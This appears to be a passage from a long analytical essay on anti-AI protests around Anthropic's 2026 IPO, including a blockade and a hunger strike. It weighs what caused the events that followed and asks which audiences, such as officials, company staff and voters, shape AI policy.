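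The rally was lawful, but around noon dozens of people from the crowd sat or stood in the entrance, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Private security guards could not persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m.

Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, counted at least four people in handcuffs. A police lieutenant told him that the four would each get a ticket and a court date before being released. One was Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. The group had said in April that it removed both founders in 2025, but its members were also outside the building that day, so a passerby could hardly have known which protesters were acting for the group.

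#### Who came

The rally attracted people with much closer ties to the AI industry and policymaking than Stop AI's founders had. Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, gave a speech, as did David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said governments should now step in.

These people have professional reputations to protect, yet they appeared at a protest against one of the most powerful companies in their field, though attending the rally does not mean they endorsed the blockade at the same event. When Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors in 2025, only a few people sat in front of them. By November 2026, dozens were willing to block an entrance, even after a jury had convicted Kaufmyn for doing so.

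That growth does not prove that earlier radical actions mobilized anyone. One participant, Raemon (2026), explained his reasons in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. He argued that Anthropic was badly overestimating its ability to manage self-improving AI and was lobbying for weak regulation. He did not mention Stop AI, the hunger strikes or the actions at OpenAI's doors. He had also made up his mind before the blockade, so it cannot have persuaded him.

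Raemon wrote his post partly for Anthropic's employees. He thought they should consider giving up their normal work to argue with their leaders, or to ask politicians for laws that would stop every company from pursuing AI self-improvement. Some employees share the protesters' fears and can also influence the company's decisions, so they are sympathizers with unusual access to a policymaking elite. A blockade might prompt them to speak up, or it might make them feel attacked and defend one another. Raemon believed many already felt that safety advocates generalized about them too much.

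#### The argument over breaking the law

Sympathizers were arguing about civil disobedience long before the blockade. In the Transformer article, published days after the lockdown at OpenAI, the writer Anton Leicht warned that a popular movement would put reasonable safety organizations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters."

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which surveyed the public about the M25 blockade, thought a radical flank could help a movement by making its issue more prominent, but could also taint the whole movement, especially through violence. Her example of a radical flank helping was Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said they had failed, but Rogers's organization credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. The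 example supports her argument only if those groups would not have succeeded anyway.

Many sympathizers seem reluctant to protest at all. Elmore has said PauseAI's demonstrations were often tiny because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." Two weeks after the blockade, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) still described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger and their openness to drastic measures.

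### Another hunger strike

Four days after the blockade, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A second person joined the next day, and several more sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Callender's action drew in a few others, although the people at the table may have been friends or fellow activists who needed little persuading.

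Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). They ranged from ending all AI development at Anthropic to putting a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on its products. Another was for the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

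Offering the company a choice of demands makes some sense as a bargaining tactic, because it can pick the one it finds easiest to accept. In the terms used for the mayor, *c* would be fairly small in engineering effort for a warning label. But customers would see the label every day. The harm from seeming to reward the protest, *r*, could also be large, because Anthropic might expect other activists to start fasting for demands of their own.

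Callender hoped to create bad press for Anthropic by continuing the hunger strike for 40 days or more, according to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026). But Callender had also said the strike could end if something else became a better use of time or if health problems passed a set limit. This weakened the threat, because Anthropic had reason to expect the strike to end without a concession. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day, which suggests that Anthropic had not met even the easiest condition.

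### Security and surveillance

The companies have reacted most visibly by protecting themselves. OpenAI called the police about the chained doors and locked down its offices after the threat, and Anthropic's security guards tried to clear its entrance before the police arrived. These are ordinary responses to a blocked door or a threat of violence, so they show little about whether executives are reconsidering their policies.

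*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that the company was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat." This is one news outlet's allegation and would need to be checked against Anthropic's own account before anyone relied on it. The most important question is whether the system looks only for threats of violence or also tracks people who organize marches. After the attack on Altman's home, any AI company would have good reason to look for threats, but monitoring lawful activists would be a different matter.

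If companies track peaceful critics, radical action could be harming moderates in ways that would not show up in polls. For example, an employee who sympathizes with PauseAI might avoid its meetings for fear that her employer would find out. The report came out two months before the blockade, so the blockade cannot have caused whatever Anthropic was doing.

Legislators' reactions are harder to judge. News coverage of these events quotes activists, police and prosecutors far more than lawmakers, and does not show whether the attack or the blockades changed how any legislator planned to vote.

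### Why it is hard to tell what caused what

Suppose a poll found that Americans trusted Anthropic less at the end of November 2026 than at the beginning. Activists might credit the blockade, but a lot happened that month:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 9 | Climate and community groups occupy Anthropic's New York lobby |
| November 18 | Prominent figures publish a statement condemning Anthropic |
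| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading; protesters rally in New York and San Francisco, and some block the San Francisco entrance |
| November 23 | Callender's hunger strike begins |

The New York occupation was part of a separate campaign against AI billionaires and the IPO. About a dozen people entered the lobby, according to *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026). The IPO went ahead ten days later, so the campaign failed in its immediate aim.

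The most serious complication is the statement published the day before the blockade, which called for curbing Anthropic's political influence and rejecting its "reckless bid for technological dominance." Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates, and a co-founder of Musk's company xAI among the signers. The institute accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of abandoning its promise to pause unsafe development.

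The statement came out before the blockade, so the blockade did not cause it. Earlier protests probably didn't either, because the signers also included prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and have little in common with Stop AI. Anyone who turned against Anthropic that week could have been persuaded by the statement, the blockade, or the company's own warning to investors that advanced AI might "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

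Timing alone doesn't show that a protest caused something. Anthropic's shares fell about 13%, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, on the same day that people sat in its doorway. It would be absurd to blame the four arrests for that loss. Attributing a fall in public trust over the same few days to the arrests relies on the same kind of evidence.

#### Activists chose the date

The Barcelona riots were informative because they happened to interrupt a survey. The blockade is less informative because activists timed it for the day when the world would be paying the most attention to Anthropic. That timing made sense if they wanted coverage, but interest in the company, and criticism of it, would have peaked that day without the blockade.

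A survey like the one around the M25 blockade would have faced the same problem, because the IPO, like the climate summit, could also have changed people's opinions. The attack on Altman's home came without warning, so researchers could learn more from a survey already under way that week. Even then, The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman only days earlier, which may have changed readers' opinion of him.

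Public opinion was also changing before these events. According to Krištopaitytė's article, 52% of Americans were already worried about AI in September 2026, so a rise in worry after November might only continue an existing trend. The experiments described earlier do not provide the missing evidence, because they studied protests about issues such as the climate and policing, and applying their results to AI involves some guesswork.

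#### Splits that began earlier

The same difficulty affects claims about sympathizers. On the day of the blockade, Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which attacked effective altruism for growing too close to AI companies. Members of this movement try to do the most good with their money and time, and have long worked on AI risk. The essay would have taken time to write, so its publication that day is weak evidence that the blockade caused a split.

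Nine days earlier, *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) had described disputes among people concerned about AI over how strictly to regulate it and whether involving the public was dangerous. Coxon had left Anthropic in September. The movement was already dividing over how to treat the companies, which may have led to both the blockade and the essays.

#### If Anthropic changes course

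If Anthropic later agreed to limit self-improving AI, it would be just as hard to tell whether the blockade was the cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written in September, two months before the blockade, that self-improvement should "be pursued very carefully, if at all." The company might act because of that belief, pressure from investors or governments, or fear of more blockades.

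The case that a blockade influenced Anthropic would be stronger if the company changed its policy soon afterward and similar companies that faced no protest did not. But protesters chose Anthropic because they believed it was closest to building self-improving AI, and a company in that position might change its policies first even without a protest.

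## Which audience matters most for AI policy?

A protest can change AI policy only by reaching the people who decide it, or someone they listen to. In November 2026, American voters settled dozens of local disputes over data centers, while officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a national rule on AI chips. So far, policymaking elites have mattered most for rules about AI models and chips, and voters for where companies can build. But elites can safely ignore the public only while few voters are following the issue.

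### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls policymaking that few voters follow "quiet politics", and argues that organized and expert interests have the most influence there. His main example, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), is the law on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules. Political parties and legislatures therefore mostly stay out of the issue, and managers get to write the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

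Politicians gain little by learning takeover law if they expect no voter to notice, so they leave it to people who already know it. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, describes one result in Britain, where the Cadbury Committee, set up to recommend good practice in running companies, gave senior managers a large say over the rules for their own behavior. A working group like this also sets the agenda, so legislators may never see the options that managers dislike most.

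Business loses this advantage when many voters care about an issue, according to Culpepper's chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010). Politicians then expect voters to notice what they do. Mark Smith's research, described in American Affairs, fits this. He examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

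But attention does not guarantee that the public wins. Culpepper (2021) notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that Swiss business associations defeated a popular proposal for an inheritance tax by convincing voters that the tax would kill small companies. Governments also depend on large companies for investment. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept making deals with German carmakers, which were central to the country's economy. An AI company can have similar power over a government that is counting on its data centers for growth.

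AI safety experts, like businesses, benefit from quiet politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how AI safety advocates worked privately for years with researchers, executives and policymakers because they feared that public attention might start a race to build superintelligent AI. If AI becomes a noisy issue, both companies and safety experts could lose some influence.

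### Scandals and protests

Scandals can quickly draw public attention to an issue that had received little. In an interview, *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'* (Gultasli), Culpepper compares them to earthquakes that release pressure in public opinion. Between 1880 and 1900, about 200 proposed American food hygiene laws failed. In 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, and federal regulation followed.

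Culpepper argues that outrage is not enough unless someone has a proposal ready. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was pushing for a state referendum on privacy. Technology companies agreed to a privacy law rather than face the vote. Mactaggart threatened escalation without any street disruption, and the threat worked because he could move the decision from legislators to an angry public.

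A radical protest can also draw attention to an issue. But while the public learns about a company's wrongdoing from a corporate scandal, news about a blockade may focus mostly on the protesters' wrongdoing, as coverage of violent protest did in the 1960s.

### Four decisions

#### Remote access to AI chips

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centers. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers now need a license for any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

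BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unheard of. The rule took effect on November 19, and the 60-day public comment period began only then, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This looks like quiet politics, but officials also faced public pressure from Congress. The House had already passed a bill to close the same loophole (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in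 Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described growing anger at Nvidia in both parties. The new rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

The Nvidia scandal at most brought forward or toughened the rule, which officials already wanted, much as the Swing riots brought forward a reform that the Whigs already supported. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were already working on it by late August.

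In May 2025 the same department announced that it would not enforce an earlier and much broader chip rule, after industry and allied governments objected. No scandal was drawing attention to chip exports then, so Culpepper's theory predicts that companies would win more easily in 2025 than in 2026. But American companies also had less reason to oppose the 2026 rule, because those that file monthly reports are exempt from its new license requirement for shipments to five countries.

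Lawmakers and security officials were most likely to change the result. The Chinese government could also have influenced it, because President Trump left the same day to meet Xi Jinping. A blockade by AI safety protesters would have added little to a dispute about China and Nvidia.

#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development in some circumstances even if its competitors did not, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's public mission.

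Executives had an obvious reason to fear competitors, who would gain from any pause, and investors, who would lose from one. They may also have feared that researchers would resign or that a government would impose stricter rules. How much each mattered is unknown. Voters had no part in the decision, and customers could only take their business elsewhere.

Public criticism of the change came late. When the organizers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic cited it, the change was nine months old and the company had not reversed it. The board, major investors and senior staff were best placed to stop it in February. Legislators could also have prevented it by making the commitment legally binding.

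#### California's AI safety law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which several leading AI companies opposed. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. After the veto, he asked academic experts for advice, and their report favored transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report when drafting the new bill, which Anthropic endorsed.

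Legislators and the governor made the decision, but experts and companies strongly influenced what could pass. Newsom had reason to fear that strict rules would drive a valuable industry out of the state, and that voters would blame him if he did nothing. The audiences most likely to change the outcome were therefore the governor, his advisers and any company willing to break with the others. Culpepper notes that when business is divided, governments can play companies off against one another.

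The vetoed bill may have made its successor look moderate by comparison. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands alone did not increase support for moderates, but those experiments tested the public, whereas a governor comparing two bills knows what each would require and who opposes it. The expert report and the weaker requirements could also explain why Newsom signed the second bill, so this one case is weak evidence for a contrast effect.

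#### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states. They sided against data centers almost every time, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

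This was clearly not quiet politics. Voters made the decision themselves after hearing from developers, local officials and neighbors, and unlike elected officials, they did not have to fear losing office. They worried about electricity bills, air pollution and water, all of which are easier to notice than a change in a company's safety policy.

Opponents of data centers could have lost votes directly if a protest had angered local residents. They were also winning, so they had much to lose from backlash and little need for disruption.

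| Decision | Who decided | Who advised | Whom they had reason to fear | Who could have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule | Treasury and National Security Council, through BIS | Security officials | Congress, after the Nvidia scandal | Lawmakers, security officials |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Chief executive and board | Company staff, the trust | Competitors, investors, staff | Board, investors, senior staff |
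| California law | Legislature and governor | Academic experts, companies | The AI industry, voters | Governor, his advisers, divided companies |
| Data center votes | Local voters | Campaigns, developers, officials | Nobody, since voters don't face reelection | The general public |

The last two columns are partly inferred from who held power, because decision makers seldom admit whom they fear. Even so, the decisions differ too much for one description of AI policy to fit them all. The chip rule was written out of public view under vocal political pressure, Anthropic's change drew little attention until critics revived the issue, and the data center votes were very public.

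### Many worried people, few deciding votes

Americans are worried about AI in general. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

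Neither result shows how many people would vote for a different candidate because of AI. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 64% of them, or 192,000, think AI is developing too fast. If 1% of those 192,000 switch from the incumbent to a challenger over AI, the incumbent loses 1,920 votes and the challenger gains 1,920, so the margin changes by 3,840. That could decide a close race, but an incumbent who expects to win by 30,000 can ignore it.

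People may also worry about something without ranking it high. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Quinnipiac asked the 73% in its poll directly about human survival, and many of them might never have raised it themselves.

Low rankings can mislead politicians too. In an American survey from about 2023, fewer than 0.5% of people called AI the most important political issue, but the figures for Medicare and Social Security were just as low, and voters would object if a politician tried to cut either program. They may also object to an AI decision that affects them personally, as the data center measures did.

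For now, politicians can be more certain that the AI industry will spend money on elections than that voters will punish them over AI. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. The public opinion measured in the AP-NORC poll makes it risky for a politician to campaign openly for faster AI development, but it does not make voting against a safety bill equally risky.

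### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Advocates disagree about whether to organize the many people who are concerned about AI. They disagree partly about radical protest, but also about whether the public will keep paying little enough attention to AI policy for experts to shape it.

#### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a badly run movement would damage the field's two valuable assets, the credibility of its experts and genuine public support. Most people know little about AI safety, so they would judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. Opponents could then use any protester's mistake against every safety proposal.

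He accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly separate. But he doubts that AI safety groups could stay separate from a movement that their donors and training programs had helped create. Senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded AI safety work and dismissing advice they could link to major donors.

Leicht's best example is a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. He thinks senators listened because the opposition seemed to come from ordinary people, with the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn speaking for them. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have called it fake.

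He also thinks a movement would struggle to change its demands. Researchers keep changing their views on which policies would make AI safer, and a movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be out of date. Its members might drift toward more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies. He prefers small groups with a narrow purpose, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material.

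#### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI argues that experts have already convinced some policymakers, who still do nothing because acting would hurt them politically. A legislator who agrees to restrict AI has to take on a growing industry, and she hears nothing from her voters about it. The group says it saw this at its February 2026 conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

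One politician's request is weak evidence. "I agree, but I need more public support" is also a polite way to refuse, and activists may hear it from politicians who would never vote for a pause. In Lipsky's terms, it may be a symbolic reward. PauseAI could test its argument by comparing legislators who heard from many constituents with similar legislators who heard only from experts.

PauseAI lists public demand as only one of five conditions for a pause. The others are agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and the ability to act quickly when some event creates an opening. It expects policy organizations and experts to provide the elite agreement and the plan. PauseAI and Leicht therefore disagree about whether experts can do this work alongside a mass movement.

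Another problem is that AI safety protests have been small. A London protest that PauseAI called the largest yet on AI safety drew about 300 people, fewer than the small crowd in the experiment on Belgian legislators. A constituency can include people who only write letters or vote, but they are less visible to politicians than protesters are.

#### A broader coalition

Other advocates want to start with issues that already anger people. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First told Transformer that safety arguments will never compete with the industry's money unless safety advocates ally with larger constituencies. Those allies would probably be people worried about jobs, surveillance, children or data centers. Transformer points out that customers, workers and investors also have power over companies.

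One danger of this approach is that a large coalition would contain many people who speak loosely, and an expert organization cannot dismiss all of them. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, another supporter of the approach, about two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, when recordings surfaced of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public should shut the work down.

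#### How the arguments fare against the four decisions

The California law is Leicht's strongest evidence, because the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then accepted a weaker one after hearing from experts. But people who favor building a movement can cite the same case, since SB 1047 was already fairly moderate and experts had helped argue for it, yet the industry still got the veto it wanted. Expert credibility seems to have helped shape an acceptable law without giving advocates the power to pass the one they first wanted.

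The chip rule is weak evidence for either side. Experts on China and export controls had pressed for tighter rules for years, and a scandal gave lawmakers a reason to demand them. A mass movement for AI safety played no visible part. PauseAI could argue that the rule would have come sooner with a constituency behind it, but it would have to explain why one would form around restrictions on renting chips.

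Anthropic's decision is harder to reconcile with Leicht's argument. The company's leaders dropped the commitment even though they know the safety arguments as well as any outside expert and employ many people who take AI risk seriously. More persuasion by credible experts was unlikely to change their decision, but a law, a threat from investors or a staff revolt might have. A movement might have helped produce such a law, though probably not by February.

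The data center votes are the clearest success for a broad public coalition. They also support Leicht's warning about movements drifting, because voters who reject a data center over its water use have not endorsed any rule on AI models. Companies can build in another town and train the same model there. The votes could slow AI development if companies run short of suitable sites, just as any shortage of power or chips could.

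Leicht and his critics can both cite the defeat of the federal moratorium as support, which suggests that they disagree less than they seem to. He agrees that public opposition defeated it, and they agree that experts must write the policies. The remaining question is whether organizing that opposition would have strengthened it or made it look fake. The answer may depend on who does the organizing, because senators would probably find it harder to dismiss a group with many local members than one funded by a few safety donors.

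### What protest scholars expect

Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 academic experts which tactics help movements succeed. They ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor. Their answers depended on what the public already thought:

| Type of issue | Experts who thought disruption was effective |
|---|---|
| High awareness and high support, such as climate change | 69% |
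| High awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccines | 30% |

AI could belong in either row of the table, depending on what protesters demand. Many Americans want slower development, so a protest for stronger regulation would start with considerable sympathy, though a demand to end all AI research permanently might not. The table has no row for issues that few people have heard of, such as the definition of a "linked data center" in the chip rule, and disruption might work quite differently on such issues.

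Some respondents made this point. Kevin Gillan of the University of Manchester noted that expertise and business support could matter more than public opinion in technical policy areas. Colin Davis of the University of Bristol argued that a movement whose demands are already popular does not always need more support and may do better to draw attention to the gap between what the public wants and what the government does. Davis's advice suits AI regulation in 2026 better than it suited most of the causes in the backlash experiments.

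The survey collected opinions rather than measurements of what protest does, and people who study protest for a living may overrate its effects. They also answered before any significant civil disobedience against AI companies had happened. Their agreement is still useful because it contradicts the simple reading of those experiments, that any tactic that makes protesters less popular must be a mistake.

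The experts also thought that movements benefit from being able to grow quickly in response to outside events. PauseAI gives this as a reason to organize before a crisis. A few policy experts can have a bill ready when a scandal breaks, as Culpepper recommends, but they cannot produce thousands of calls to Congress that week unless someone has already found people willing to call.

### When Europeans noticed GM crops

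Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops shows how quickly a technical issue can become a public one. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of the technology, and scientists, companies and officials discussed it mostly among themselves. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

Some of the events behind this rise were unrelated to GM crops. In March 1996 the British government linked mad cow disease to deaths in humans, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. The first shipments of GM crops arrived the same year, and in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Newspapers began to stress the risks of GM food. Activists got a lot of coverage with small, strange protests, such as occupying the headquarters of the biotechnology company Monsanto while dressed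 as superheroes.

The public influenced several groups of decision makers in turn. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999 because shoppers could easily buy from a competitor. National governments, some of which included Green parties, banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more GM crops, and new approvals stopped for several years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

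Companies had better scientists and large budgets, including $5 million for a single Monsanto advertising campaign, but the issue did not stay quiet because the public stopped deferring to them. An accident or scandal could make the public stop deferring to companies on AI policy too, even if it has little to do with the risks that AI safety experts worry about most.

The comparison has limits. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, while many people now use AI at work or at home. European governments could also restrict crops without fearing that a rival country would gain a military advantage, and the chip rule shows that the American government takes that fear seriously when it comes to AI. GM campaigners had allies in government, and retailers could act on their own within months. Activists who want to limit AI training have no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets.

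The protests also happened alongside the mad cow scare and a change in newspaper coverage, so nobody can tell from this history how much of the result was due to activists. Small protests drew attention in Europe when people were already losing trust, and the same protests might have achieved nothing in 1986.

### Company staff and expert advisers

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers who would be hard to replace. That gives employees who share the protesters' fears power that ordinary sympathizers lack.

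Staff have used this power before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google decided not to renew its contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within days. The OpenAI case shows that staff pressure can be strong but need not favor caution. Many employees owned shares and so stood to gain from the company's success, and Anthropic's employees had even more reason to think about share prices in the month of its IPO.

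Outside advisers matter because business has less influence over policy when experts disagree in public. Culpepper argues that leaving decisions to expert committees usually favors business, because companies appoint or employ many of the experts. A researcher who resigns and testifies that a company's safety plan is inadequate, for example, gives legislators a reason to stop deferring to the company, and can answer technical questions that a protester probably can't.

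Radical protest could affect advisers who already have doubts in opposite ways. One might find it easier to propose an outside audit when protesters are demanding that the company close. Another might keep quiet so that colleagues do not associate her with people who chain doors shut.

The target and tone of a protest probably matter more to AI company employees than its size. Anthropic's employees had to see or walk around the protesters in its entrance, while most Americans at most read about them. A worried researcher can support a demand to publish safety tests when it comes up in a meeting, but she may side with her managers if protesters call everyone who works there reckless.

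No experiment has tested how radical protest affects AI staff or government advisers. Polls of the general public cannot show this, because a national sample of 1,000 adults is unlikely to include even one person who works on safety at a leading AI company. Researchers would learn more from an anonymous survey of employees that was already running when a blockade began, especially if it asked whether employees had since raised a concern with a manager, signed a letter or applied for another job.
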